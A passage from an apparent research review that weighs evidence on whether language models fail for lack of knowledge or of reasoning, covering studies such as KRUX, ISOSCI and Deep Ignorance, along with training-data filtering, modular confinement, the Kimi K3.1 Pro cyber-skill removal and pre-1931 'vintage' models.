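Right answers are ambiguous too, because a model may have worked the answer out or remembered it from a similar problem. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by how much the model must process the information. Recall means finding a relevant fact and using it largely unchanged, while reasoning means deriving something new through intermediate steps such as calculation or comparison. Most questions need some of each, so they place questions on a continuum. A model's written reasoning can show where it went wrong, but earlier studies cited in the paper found that models' explanations sometimes don't match how they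 reached their answers.

### Sorting the questions

One approach is to sort test questions by whether they mainly require knowledge or reasoning, then compare a model's scores on the two groups. Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for 11 sets of biomedical questions in *Reasoning or Knowledge*. They trained a small language model to sort the questions, using exam questions that experts had already labelled. It classed only 32.8 per cent of the biomedical questions as needing several steps of reasoning, although developers often use these sets to test medical reasoning.

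Every general-purpose model they tested did better on the factual questions, and so did HuatuoGPT-o1, a small model trained for medicine.

| Model | Factual questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 77.0% | 68.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 73.0% | 58.5% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 56.9% | 44.8% |

The reasoning questions also require medical knowledge, so wrong answers to them don't show that these models know medicine they can't reason with. In one question, a mechanic who has been repairing a farm tractor arrives at hospital short of breath, with wheezing lungs and constricted pupils, and the model has to choose a treatment. The symptoms suggest pesticide poisoning, but a model can work that out only if it knows that some pesticides constrict both the pupils and the airways. If it picks the wrong drug, it may have lacked that knowledge rather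 than reasoned badly.

The labels are also uncertain. On a test sample with equal numbers of both kinds of question, medically trained annotators agreed with the original labels only 79 per cent of the time. A rule based only on the number of words in the question matched the labels 72 per cent of the time. The comparison may therefore be partly between short and long questions.

When Thapa and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, to think step by step, its score rose from 48.4 to 56.9 per cent on the factual questions and from 36.0 to 40.7 per cent on the others. The instruction cannot have given the model any new facts, yet it helped more on the questions that were supposed to depend mainly on facts. This makes it hard to treat scores on those questions as a measure of stored facts.

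The second result comes from an experiment with misleading hints. In an earlier version of the study, *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) started a model's answer with a wrong guess and an expression of doubt, then let the model continue. MedReason, another small medical model, fell from 54.9 to 28.1 per cent on the factual questions. Some of its earlier right answers were probably lucky guesses that changed with the hint. But its stored knowledge was the same with and without the hint, so missing facts cannot explain the fall. The hint made almost no difference to o4-mini.

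In the earlier version, the researchers also tried to improve the two abilities separately, but training on either kind of question raised both scores. They first used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, on 7,627 hard reasoning questions. This raised the model's score by 3.1 points on factual questions and 1.9 points on reasoning questions. Training on the same number of hard factual questions raised the scores by 2.2 and 1.6 points, respectively.

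Wang and colleagues looked for the difference between knowledge and reasoning inside the models instead. For 24 sets of questions, they measured how widely a model spreads its attention over the words of a question and how many of its internal values stay close to zero. The patterns differed systematically between sets that mostly require facts and sets that mostly require reasoning. They don't claim that the patterns show what caused an answer, and they did most of this work on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which are small by current standards. Like the sorting of questions, the method describes what a kind of task demands, but it can't yet show why a model got a particular problem wrong.

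### Giving a model the facts

A more direct test is to give the model the relevant knowledge and see whether it then succeeds. If it does, it probably lacked the knowledge or couldn't recall it, and if it still fails, its reasoning is more likely at fault. *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into a three-step procedure called KRUX.

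1. A strong reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, works through a science question and writes out its reasoning.
2. R1 then goes over that text and lists each fact in it as a general sentence that doesn't refer to the question.
3. The researchers put the list in front of the question and give both to a weaker model.

The weaker models were Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Li and colleagues also made reasoning-trained versions of both by training them further on R1's worked solutions to nearly a million mathematics and science problems. They tested all of these models on GPQA, which has 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology.

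| Model | Without R1's facts | With R1's facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning-trained | 40.8% | 54.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.1% | 43.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning-trained | 39.4% | 54.7% |

Guessing would score 25 per cent, so Llama by itself did little better than chance. Both original models did better with the list of facts than their reasoning-trained versions did without it. The extra text alone does not explain the gain, because Qwen scored 34.2 per cent when it received facts from its own reasoning.

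The benefits of facts and of reasoning training also roughly add up. For Qwen, the facts added 11.9 points, the training added 5.5, and the two together added 19.2. For Llama, the figures were 15.4, 11.3 and 26.6. The two seem to repair partly different weaknesses, because if they repaired the same one, the second should have added little to the first.

Even with the facts and the training, both models got about 45 per cent of the questions wrong. R1 makes mistakes too, so some of those errors may come from statements of R1's that are false or leave out something essential, rather than from failures of reasoning.

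Before running KRUX, Li and colleagues combined ten existing science tests into a suite of 15,567 questions called SciReas. From these they selected 1,260 hard questions to form SciReas-Pro. A question qualified if either of two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o4-mini, got it wrong after reasoning briefly but right after reasoning at length. The researchers compared the two answers for a sample of the questions and attributed 90 per cent of the failures to poor reasoning rather than missing knowledge.

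The way SciReas-Pro's problems were selected explains much of the apparent conflict with the KRUX result. A model that solves a problem after thinking longer must already have had the facts, or been able to derive them, so SciReas-Pro leaves out problems for which the model lacked the knowledge. The selection can't rule out the third cause of the wrong answer about oxygen, since the longer reasoning may have helped the model remember something.

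### Remembering the facts and choosing them

Li and colleagues tested whether reasoning training helps a model recall knowledge. They used a version of Qwen whose extra training consisted of long reasoning in mathematics, with no added science. It scored 39.5 per cent on GPQA, about four percentage points more than the original model.

They turned each fact in the maths-trained model's reasoning into a multiple-choice question and tested both models. The original model answered 72.3 per cent correctly and the maths-trained one 73.0 per cent, so the training seems to have added almost no relevant knowledge. Then they gave the original model the facts that its maths-trained version had used. This raised its score on the science and mathematics subjects of MMLU-Pro, a broad test, from 59.0 per cent with its own facts to 63.7 per cent. The original model could already answer questions on most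 of these facts as well as the maths-trained one could, but it had not produced them in its own reasoning when they were needed.

The check is a little weak because recognising a fact among several options is easier than recalling it. The two models could also have equal averages while each knew some facts that the other didn't. Still, the conclusion fits the medical results, in which the instruction to think step by step raised scores on factual questions.

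One result fits less well with the idea that practice in mathematics made the model much better at recalling science. Of the 1,260 problems in SciReas-Pro, only 88 involve no calculation. The original Qwen solved 11 of these, the maths-trained version 12 and a science-trained version 21. Much better recall should have helped the maths-trained version here too. With so few problems, all of them hard, a moderate benefit could easily have gone unnoticed, but part of that version's advantage on other problems may just be better calculation.

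KRUX also supplies the choice of which facts to list, and making that choice is a large part of what an expert does. The undergraduate in Chi's study who got the block-and-spring problem wrong had surely heard of the conservation of energy, but he did not see that it mattered there. He would probably have solved the problem if his instructions had included the sentence "Energy is conserved".

A list can also contain some of the reasoning. Li and colleagues print the lists for one GPQA question about a treatment that makes cells skip a faulty part of a gene. The question is which of four structures plays no part in the treatment. R1's list says that one of the four is not directly involved in the process the treatment relies on and that another is unrelated to it, which leaves a model that reads the list carefully with only two options. The list from Qwen's own reasoning says that the treatment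 does not involve one of the structures, which amounts to an answer. Li and colleagues reviewed the lists from 300 pieces of reasoning and found none that revealed the answer, but these two come close.

They tested the objection by mixing R1's list of facts for each MMLU-Pro question with its lists for five other questions in the same subject, then shuffling the result. Qwen still gained 5.9 points, compared with 9.8 from the original list, and Llama gained 10.4 instead of 12.8. The models could therefore use the facts even when they were mixed with others. But the right facts were still there, along with any hints they contained, and Qwen lost about two-fifths of its gain when it had to find them. A better test would be to give the models a textbook chapter written by someone who had never seen the question.

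The objection is partly right. Facts from the maths-trained model raised the original Qwen's MMLU-Pro score by 4.6 points, although the original recognised those facts about as well as the maths-trained model did. R1's facts added 9.8 points on the same test. A good part of that gain may therefore have come from R1's choice of facts rather than from the facts themselves.

It is less clear whether choosing which facts to use counts as field knowledge. Knowing when to think of energy is part of knowing physics. But the maths-trained model chose more useful science facts without having studied more science, so some of the skill may be general, such as checking what a problem depends on before calculating. If so, an AI that performs poorly in one science could improve at it by becoming a better reasoner, provided it has already learned the facts.

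### Problems with the same steps

The second method keeps the reasoning fixed and changes the knowledge. *ISOSCI* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) presents 144 pairs of problems. The two problems in a pair come from different sciences and should need the same steps in the same order, but share no facts or formulas. In the first example, one problem is about a gas and the other is about an acid.

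| | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Find the pressure of 2.0 moles of gas at 300 kelvin in 49.2 litres | Find the pH of a weak acid with concentration 0.10 and dissociation constant 0.000018 |
| Formula to recall | *PV* = *nRT* | pH = −log √(*K*ₐ*C*) |
| Steps | Recall the formula, insert the values, calculate | Recall the formula, insert the values, calculate |
| Answer | 1.0 atmosphere | 2.9 |

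A model that solves the first problem but fails the second can evidently recall a formula and put numbers into it. Abdaljalil and colleagues infer that it fails the second because it lacks knowledge of acids.

The researchers took most of the original problems from existing science tests and had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, write the partner problems. Three models then rated each pair on whether the steps matched and the knowledge differed. About half of the 429 candidate pairs passed, and the researchers kept 144 of them to balance the sciences. Two people with doctoral-level training checked a sample of 50 candidates and mostly agreed with the models.

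Abdaljalil and colleagues used the pairs to find out what a reasoning mode improves. They made five comparisons, each between a model that reasons at length and one that doesn't. In two of them it was the same model with its reasoning switched on and off. A *gain* is a problem that the reasoning version gets right and the other gets wrong. If reasoning at length makes a model better at carrying out steps, they argued, gains should appear on both members of a pair, because the steps are the same. If it mainly helps the model find knowledge, gains should appear on one member only. They defined the ratio

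$$p_{\text{know}} = \frac{k_s + k_t}{k_s + k_t + k_b}$$

where *k* counts pairs. The subscript *s* stands for a gain on the original problem only, *t* for a gain on its partner only, and *b* for gains on both. Over the five comparisons, the counts were 41, 22 and 6. So 63 of the 69 pairs with any gain had it on one member only, and the ratio was 91.3 per cent. Abdaljalil and colleagues concluded that on short science problems, a reasoning mode works mainly as a longer search for knowledge.

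### What chance alone would produce

The ratio would be high even if the gains had nothing to do with knowledge. Suppose that each problem shows a gain with probability *p*, independently of its partner. A pair then has exactly one gain with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) and two gains with probability *p*², so the expected ratio is

$$\frac{2p(1-p)}{2p(1-p) + p^2} = \frac{2(1-p)}{2-p}$$

When gains are rare, *p* is small and the ratio is close to 1, because both members of a pair seldom show a gain. The five comparisons covered 1,440 problems and produced 75 gains (63 pairs had one gain and 6 had two), so *p* was about 5.2 per cent. If gains were scattered at random at that rate, about 97 per cent of the pairs with any gain would have only one, compared with the 91.3 per cent observed.

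If anything, the data point slightly the other way. Six pairs had gains on both members, where chance would produce about two, and a result that high would occur by luck only two or three times in a hundred. But four of the six came from a single comparison, between QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. The two problems in a pair also tend to have the same format and similar difficulty, which would make gains coincide too. Six pairs are too few to show that the reasoning mode improves the steps.

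A real improvement in reasoning could also show up on only one problem in a pair. Finding the pressure of the gas takes a multiplication and a division, while finding the pH takes a square root and a logarithm. If a model can already do the first calculation and longer reasoning keeps it from making mistakes on the second, only the acid problem shows a gain, and the ratio counts that gain as knowledge. Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge that such cases raise their figure, and call it an upper bound.

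In two of the comparisons, switching on reasoning hardly changed the number of problems solved. Of the 288 problems, Qwen3-32B solved 21 only with reasoning and 20 only without it. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the counts were 8 and 9. When the two counts are this close, the problems solved only with reasoning are probably mostly ones that the model could get right or wrong on any given attempt.

In the third main comparison, the reasoning model, OpenAI's o3-mini, solved 16 problems that GPT-4o-mini got wrong but failed on 87 that GPT-4o-mini got right. In tests by Abdaljalil and colleagues, o3-mini scored only 60 per cent on MMLU-STEM, an older science test. Li and colleagues measured 82 to 85 per cent for the same model on the science and mathematics parts of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to that test. The difference suggests that something in the procedure, such as the automatic reading of answers,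 marked many of o3-mini's correct answers as wrong.

Across all the tests in the study, 23 per cent of calls to the models produced no valid response, mostly because the model reached its length limit before it finished. The problem was worst for Qwen3-32B, which gave no usable answer to about 30 per cent of the paired problems in either mode. Some of its gains may therefore come from cases where only one of the two answers was cut off. Leaving out the invalid responses lowered the ratio for the three main comparisons only from 95.3 to 94.4 per cent, but this does little to rule out the problem, because the ratio stays high however the gains arise.

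Some pairs don't fit the definition either. One problem, labeled "physics", is about the average oxygen intake of people on a treadmill, and its partner is about the concentration of a salt solution. Both need the same theorem from statistics, and neither requires physics or chemistry. The listed answer is 0.6247 for both, but the numbers in the partner problem give about 0.88. A model that solved both correctly would get credit for only one, which pushes the ratio up again.

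The idea behind the pairs is still good. Running every problem several times would improve the method, because a lucky answer would be less likely to count as a gain. Combining it with KRUX, by giving the models the formulas for both problems, would also help. If a model then failed on both problems in a pair more often than would be expected by chance, that would be good evidence that it has trouble with the steps themselves. It would also be worth testing newer models, because all those that Abdaljalil and colleagues compared date from 2024 and 2025.

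### Facts that a model holds but cannot recall

Abdaljalil and colleagues may still be right that reasoning at length helps a model recall what it knows. Better evidence comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at Google and the Technion in Israel tested whether models lack a fact or fail to recall it. They asked 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They repeated every question eight times, with and without reasoning.

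The researchers could not look inside the commercial models, so they defined storing and knowing a fact by the models' behaviour. A model *stores* a fact if, given the original Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears, it can supply the answer more than half the time without reasoning. A model *knows* a fact if it can also answer ordinary questions about it, however they are worded and in either direction. For example, it should be able to say where the band Oasis played its first concert, and also which famous band first played at the Boardwalk club.

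The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. But they failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent of them without reasoning, and 11 or 12 per cent even with it. Most of their mistakes were therefore about facts they had stored.

The two definitions account for some of this gap. A model counts as storing a fact if it succeeds on either of two tasks, each of which comes with a helpful passage, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four of the ordinary questions. But the gap is too large for the definitions to explain fully. Even when the questions ran in the same direction as the original text, GPT-5 recalled only 82.9 per cent of the facts it had stored.

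In the models designed for reasoning, turning reasoning on recovered between 40 and 65 per cent of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20 per cent of the facts they had not stored. If reasoning helped mainly by working answers out or improving guesses, one might expect it to help more with facts the models didn't have. These facts are also the kind that nobody could deduce, such as where a band first played. Calderon and colleagues compare the effect to finding a name on the tip of one's tongue by thinking of related things.

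*Thinking to Recall* (2026) also tests Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off, using two sets of factual questions. According to Calderon and colleagues, it identifies two ways in which reasoning helps. Writing a longer text gives the model more computation before it has to answer, and writing down related facts can help it recall the one it needs. The second may explain why, in KRUX, the maths-trained Qwen brought up useful facts that the original also had.

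Current training may not teach models to make full use of reasoning when they recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that telling four reasoning models to "think step-by-step" slightly improved their answers to factual questions. One of them, GPT-OSS-20B, gained a little over one percentage point on each of two tests. The same instruction did not help with mathematics, perhaps because the models had already learned to reason well about it. They seem to reason less thoroughly when recalling facts than when calculating, though the effect is small.

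Model size affects how far the KRUX results apply to stronger models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, had not stored 85 per cent of the facts, while the largest, with 27 billion, had not stored 23 per cent. Li and colleagues gave R1's facts only to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which may not have stored many of them. A much larger model would probably have stored more, so a list of facts would mainly help it recall them.

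Results for rare facts are the most relevant to a science that a model has seldom read about. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages, not far below the 99.5 per cent from the most visited fifth. But without reasoning it could recall only 63.3 per cent of the rarer facts it had stored, compared with 84.6 per cent of the more popular ones. A strong model may therefore have stored more about an obscure subject than its answers without reasoning suggest.

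This might not hold for a whole science. The facts in the study can each be stated in a single step, and Wikipedia is one of the sources developers are most likely to include in training. A model has probably stored less of what appears only in specialised journals, and its training data cannot include what nobody wrote down, such as how short the capacitor lead of a TEA laser had to be. Researchers cannot tell from wrong answers alone which of these facts a model is missing, so those who need to be certain have to control what goes into its training.

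## AI models trained without a field's knowledge

To test whether a general AI could lack one science, researchers can leave that science out of a model's training text. They can then be fairly sure the model hasn't learned it. If the model fails at that science but does as well at everything else as a model trained on the full text, its general ability did not depend on learning it. This is the most direct test so far, and researchers have run versions of it for biology, medicine, computer security, and everything written after a chosen date.

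A good test should compare models that differ only in whether their training data included the field's text. The models also need enough general ability for the result to apply to a general reasoner. So far, the careful comparisons have used small models, and the one highly capable model was trained with only some of the relevant material removed.

| Design | What researchers do | What it can show |
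|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Delete a subject's text before training | Whether general ability can develop without the subject |
| Later removal | Alter a finished model until it fails at the subject | Whether the model can do other work while it cannot use the subject |
| Confinement | Steer what the model learns about a subject into one part of the network, then switch that part off | Whether a network can store the subject apart from the rest |
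| Historical text | Train only on text from before a certain date | What a model can work out about later discoveries |

### Filtering out part of biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) wanted a freely downloadable model that knew little about the parts of biology most open to misuse, so they filtered its training text in four steps.

1. They started with about 15,000 scientific papers that experts had assigned to the subject. A language model picked out specialist terms from these papers, and the researchers dropped terms that are common throughout biology. This left a list of 6,178.
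2. A simple program searched for the terms in 410 million web documents. About 92 per cent of the documents contained fewer than two of them and stayed in the training set.
3. For a strict filter, the researchers threw out all the rest. For a milder one, a second language model, which they had trained to recognise the subject, checked the flagged documents from the final stage of training and put about half of them back.
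4. They made up the difference with other or repeated text, so that every model read the same 550 billion *tokens* (words or parts of words).

When tested on labelled documents, the word list flagged 98 per cent of those on the subject, but 56 per cent of what it flagged was about something else. The strict filter therefore also removed a lot of harmless science.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered and unfiltered text and compared their scores.

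| Test | No filter | Strict filter | Milder filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed subject, with four possible answers in view | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Removed subject, with each answer judged separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge in 57 subjects | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Physical common sense | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| Guessing the last word of a passage | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
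| Choosing how an everyday scene continues | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

Guessing would score 25 per cent on the removed subject. The filtered models lost about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing when they saw all the answers together, and nearly all of it when they had to judge each answer separately. The difference probably comes from clues in the answers. In the original version of the test, always picking the longest answer would have scored 46 per cent. The researchers dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone, but weaker clues may remain in the remaining questions.

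The filtered models might also have done badly because the filter had removed exam-style questions, so they were less used to the format. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by giving the unfiltered model and the more mildly filtered one nearly 99,000 practice questions on other subjects. Both improved by about two points on the removed subject, and the gap between them stayed at about ten points.

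Scores on everything else hardly changed. The main exception is the last-word test, where the model with the milder filter gained seven points. The practice questions also raised scores on that test by eight to ten points, so it seems to be sensitive to small changes in training, and the gain probably has little to do with biology. The filtered models could also answer questions on the missing subject when given a passage containing the answer, which suggests that they had lost the facts but kept the ability to use them.

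This is good evidence that a model can lack one area of knowledge without becoming worse in others. But even the unfiltered model got fewer than half of the general-knowledge questions right, so it was a weak general reasoner. The filtering also removed only part of biology, and the filtered model was still trained on text about cells, genes and evolution.

### Removing medicine and keeping biology

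A harder test is to remove a whole field from the training data while keeping the most closely related field. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medicine while keeping biology.

Rathi and Radford filtered single tokens as well as whole documents, because a model can learn a surprising amount from fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was trained only on English documents but learned basic French from the little French that some of them quoted. Similarly, a model could learn some medicine from a biography that mentions a disease and its treatment. The filter could blank out those words and leave the rest of the biography in place. In another version, the model could still see the medical words but was not trained to predict them.

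The largest models trained without medical knowledge, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored at about the level of guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. When the models answered medical questions in their own words, they were correct only about a tenth as often as an ordinary model. Their scores did not fall noticeably on questions about biology, the other sciences or non-scientific subjects.

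The researchers also measured how well the models predicted medical articles. With token filtering, the largest model did only as well as an ordinary model that had received one seven-thousandth of the training. With whole documents deleted instead, it did as well as one that had received about one-thirtieth. The token-filtering result may exaggerate how little the model knows, because a model that was never trained to predict medical words will give them a low probability even if it has learned something about what they mean. The exam scores are therefore better evidence of what the models know.

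Finer measurements show that neighbouring sciences overlap somewhat. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small models on the English Wikipedia with and without its biology articles. The models trained without them were better at predicting articles on history and culture, since more of their training went to those, but worse at predicting articles on chemistry, medicine and the environment. Evidently, the models trained with biology learned something from it that helped with all three.

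The same overlap appears in newer work. *DETER* (November 2026) goes beyond filtering by training a model to predict medical text badly. When this training covers whole medical documents, the model also gets worse at biology. Limiting it to the medical words reduces the damage to biology but makes the ignorance of medicine less durable.

The exam results are consistent with the prediction results, because a multiple-choice exam is too coarse to detect a small drop in ability, especially in a model that knows little to begin with. Together, the results suggest that a model trained without one science is slightly worse at neighbouring sciences and barely worse at distant ones.

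### Removing knowledge from a finished model

Altering a finished model takes much less computation than training a new one on filtered text. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with *circuit breaking*, which scrambles a model's internal activity whenever it reads text on the unwanted subject. The results were similar at first. Circuit breaking lowered scores more on questions that listed possible answers, while filtering lowered them more on questions that did not. Neither method did much harm to other abilities.

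But the filtered models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge more than ten times as well as the best models that the researchers had altered after training. Shilov and colleagues found a similar contrast in their Wikipedia models, where an established method of removing knowledge after training held out against such attempts for only about a seventh as long as strict filtering. The altered models had apparently kept much of the knowledge but could no longer use it, like the models in Google's experiment, which had stored facts they could not recall.

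Another reason later removal is weaker evidence about Bensinger's claim is that a model that learned physics and then lost it may owe some of its general ability to physics. For instance, practice with equations of motion might have improved its reasoning about rates of change in economics, and that improvement could survive the removal. Such a model would show that a general reasoner can be without physics now, but only filtering physics from the training data tests whether one could have developed without it.

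### Confining a subject to part of the network

Filters miss some of the material they are meant to remove, and a model can learn from it. Shilov and colleagues therefore tried to control where a model stores what it learns. In each layer of a model with 254 million parameters, they reserved for biology one of the 32 units that relate words to one another and 64 of the 4,096 units that process each word.

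1. When the model read a biology article, only the reserved part could change.
2. For a random tenth of the other articles, the reserved part was switched off, so the rest of the network had to manage without it.
3. The researchers treated the remaining nine-tenths as unlabelled, and these articles could change the whole network.
4. After training, the researchers set the reserved part to zero.

The finished model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered text, including one whose filter had also removed text on chemistry, medicine and the environment. It kept more knowledge of those three subjects than that model did, but training was about 5 or 6 per cent less efficient.

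The method works partly because, once the reserved part of the network has learned some biology, training on an unlabelled biology article also mostly changes that part. Shilov and colleagues measured this effect in a separate experiment. They trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to confine the Spanish to the reserved part, but left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they switched off the reserved part, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 1 million tokens of it.

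In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave virology, computer security, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp a removable module each. They expressed a model's knowledge of a subject as a *compute ratio*. A model has a ratio of 0.60 for virology if it predicts virology papers as well as an ordinary model did 60 per cent of the way through its training.

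Switching off a module lowered the ratio for its subject about as much as filtering did, and performance on general text stayed almost the same. When the researchers labelled only half of the training text, modules worked better than filtering, with an average ratio for the removed subjects of 0.60 compared with 0.85, because filtering doesn't remove unlabelled text.

Of the subjects tested in these experiments, nuclear physics is the closest to Bensinger's own example. But the models were also trained on web pages, computer code and a broad sample of scientific papers, which presumably included other physics. Roland and colleagues also let half of the specialised training change the shared part of the network. The experiment therefore shows that much of a model's knowledge of a subject can be stored separately, but not that the shared part developed without any contribution from that knowledge.

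Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison with models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Filtering set larger models back further on the missing subjects, while the loss on other subjects stayed small. The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn how language works, which they can learn from any text, while larger ones go on to learn what is specific to a field. Rathi and Radford found the same trend for medicine. If greater general ability made up for missing knowledge, the gap should eventually shrink as models grow. It did not shrink in these experiments, although a model with 5 billion parameters is still small.

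Most large models now consist partly of *experts*, sections of the network that each handle some of the input. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026) uses this structure to move hazardous knowledge into extra experts that the developer can remove. Text on the hazardous subject can change only the extra experts, while the original experts train on general text without the extra ones. What the original experts already know about the subject then fades, because nothing in their training uses it any more. This could make confinement possible in existing models, whereas Shilov and Roland had to train theirs from the start.

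### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the overlap with programming

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from which it had tried to remove skill in cyberattacks. The model is far more capable than those in *Deep Ignorance* and has about 3 trillion parameters, over 400 times as many. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot did not want to release a model that extended the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks, so it removed material on the subject while keeping general programming.

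Moonshot compared the model with a similar version that had kept the material, using a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. According to The Indian Express, the version with the material scored 90.5 per cent and the released model scored 81.0 per cent, which was still better than its predecessor.

The filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, which is a larger effect than the fall of 9.5 points may suggest. The released model, trained without the removed material, still succeeded at about four-fifths of the tasks. Its remaining skill must have come from something else, most likely general programming and reasoning.

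To find a flaw in a program, one has to work out what the program will do with input its author did not expect. Ordinary programmers do this whenever they look for the cause of a crash. A model that can write and repair software therefore already has much of the skill it needs to find flaws, even if it has read little about attacks. By contrast, a model cannot work out which symptoms go with a rare disease from skill at programming or reasoning alone.

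O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. This could explain why, in other researchers' experiments, removing abusive text from the training data did not reliably stop models from producing harmful text. Programming skill is not a tendency in this sense, but it also comes from a huge number of documents, and removing them all would ruin the model's ability to program.

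Kimi K3.1 Pro is only moderate evidence for this explanation, because its training still included some material on computer security. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed material from two later phases of training, the *mid-training* text that follows most of pretraining and the reinforcement learning tasks. The ordinary web text used earlier in training would normally include a good deal about computer security, so some of the 81 per cent may depend on specialist knowledge that Moonshot left in.

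The comparison with biology is also inexact, because O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on facts, while Moonshot tested its model on tasks. General skill might have helped more on a biology test that required planning and interpreting experiments, and less on a quiz about the history of computer viruses. The models also differed in size, and a large model can learn more from the few relevant documents that remain. A fairer comparison would remove both subjects from the same model at the same stage, and test facts and tasks in each.

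A model trained without a field's knowledge is more likely to have a lasting gap in cell biology, which consists largely of separate facts, than in mechanics, much of which a good reasoner could work out. Roland and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to cleanly remove an ability that overlaps heavily with abilities a developer wants to keep.

### Models that have read only old text

Training a model only on historical text excludes later knowledge without requiring researchers to decide which documents belong to a science. A model trained on nothing written after 1930 should have no knowledge of the structure of DNA or of digital computers, however well it reasons. Researchers call such systems *vintage* language models.

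The best-documented of these models is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe in *Introducing talkie*. They trained the 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and the same amount of computation, but on web pages.

The twin did better on standard tests, but removing the many questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models were similar in basic language understanding and in handling numbers. A model can therefore develop these general abilities even when its training leaves out almost a century of science, though doing research requires far more than these abilities.

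Levine and colleagues also tested whether vintage models could learn to program in Python, which dates from 1991. They showed each model several Python functions as examples, then gave it a new problem and 100 attempts to solve it. The modern models did far better. The vintage models solved a few problems, and larger ones did slightly better, but only when the answer was a single line or a small change to one of the examples.

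In the best of these solutions, talkie received a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and had to write one that decodes it. It copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. The change required recognizing that subtraction undoes addition and applying that to a kind of text it had never been trained on. This is hardly competence in programming, but it shows some general knowledge beginning to carry over to a new field, which the learning sense of general ability requires.

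There is less evidence about later science. Hassabis has asked whether a model with no text from after 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Levine and colleagues propose similar tests with inventions from just after 1930, such as Sikorsky's helicopter and Turing's theoretical computing machine, but they give no results. They did measure how well talkie predicted the text of short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. Its prediction error rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This shows that talkie has little knowledge of later history, but not whether it could work out any later science.

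### Checking for leaks

Such tests prove nothing if the model's training data describes the discovery. Later text can get into the data through a wrong date in a library catalogue, or through a modern introduction or footnote in an old book. Levine and colleagues built a program to find phrases that would be out of place in text from before 1931, and removed the documents it flagged.

Levine and colleagues then questioned the models about later events. An earlier, 7-billion-parameter version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The training that taught talkie to hold a conversation may also have introduced modern influence, because it used modern Claude models to judge talkie's answers and take part in its practice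 conversations. Levine and colleagues noticed this influence when the smaller model began to answer in the style of a web article, putting everything in lists.

Another check compares how well a model predicts text from before and after its cut-off date. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) does this for several models by measuring *bits per byte*, roughly how much information a model still needs to get each character right. A lower figure means better prediction.

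| Model | Parameters | Cut-off | Earlier text | Later text | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 41% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 30% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 40% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 | 19% |

Later text is harder for all four models to predict, as expected, but the size of the increase in difficulty is a poor measure of how much later text leaked into their training data. TimeCapsuleLLM has the smallest increase, perhaps only because it predicts the earlier text so badly, while talkie has the largest and still has information about the United Nations. A few leaked pages hardly affect an average over a large amount of text, but they could be enough to reveal a scientific discovery. Anyone who wants to credit a vintage model with a discovery will need to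 search its training text for that idea.

### How much the small size matters

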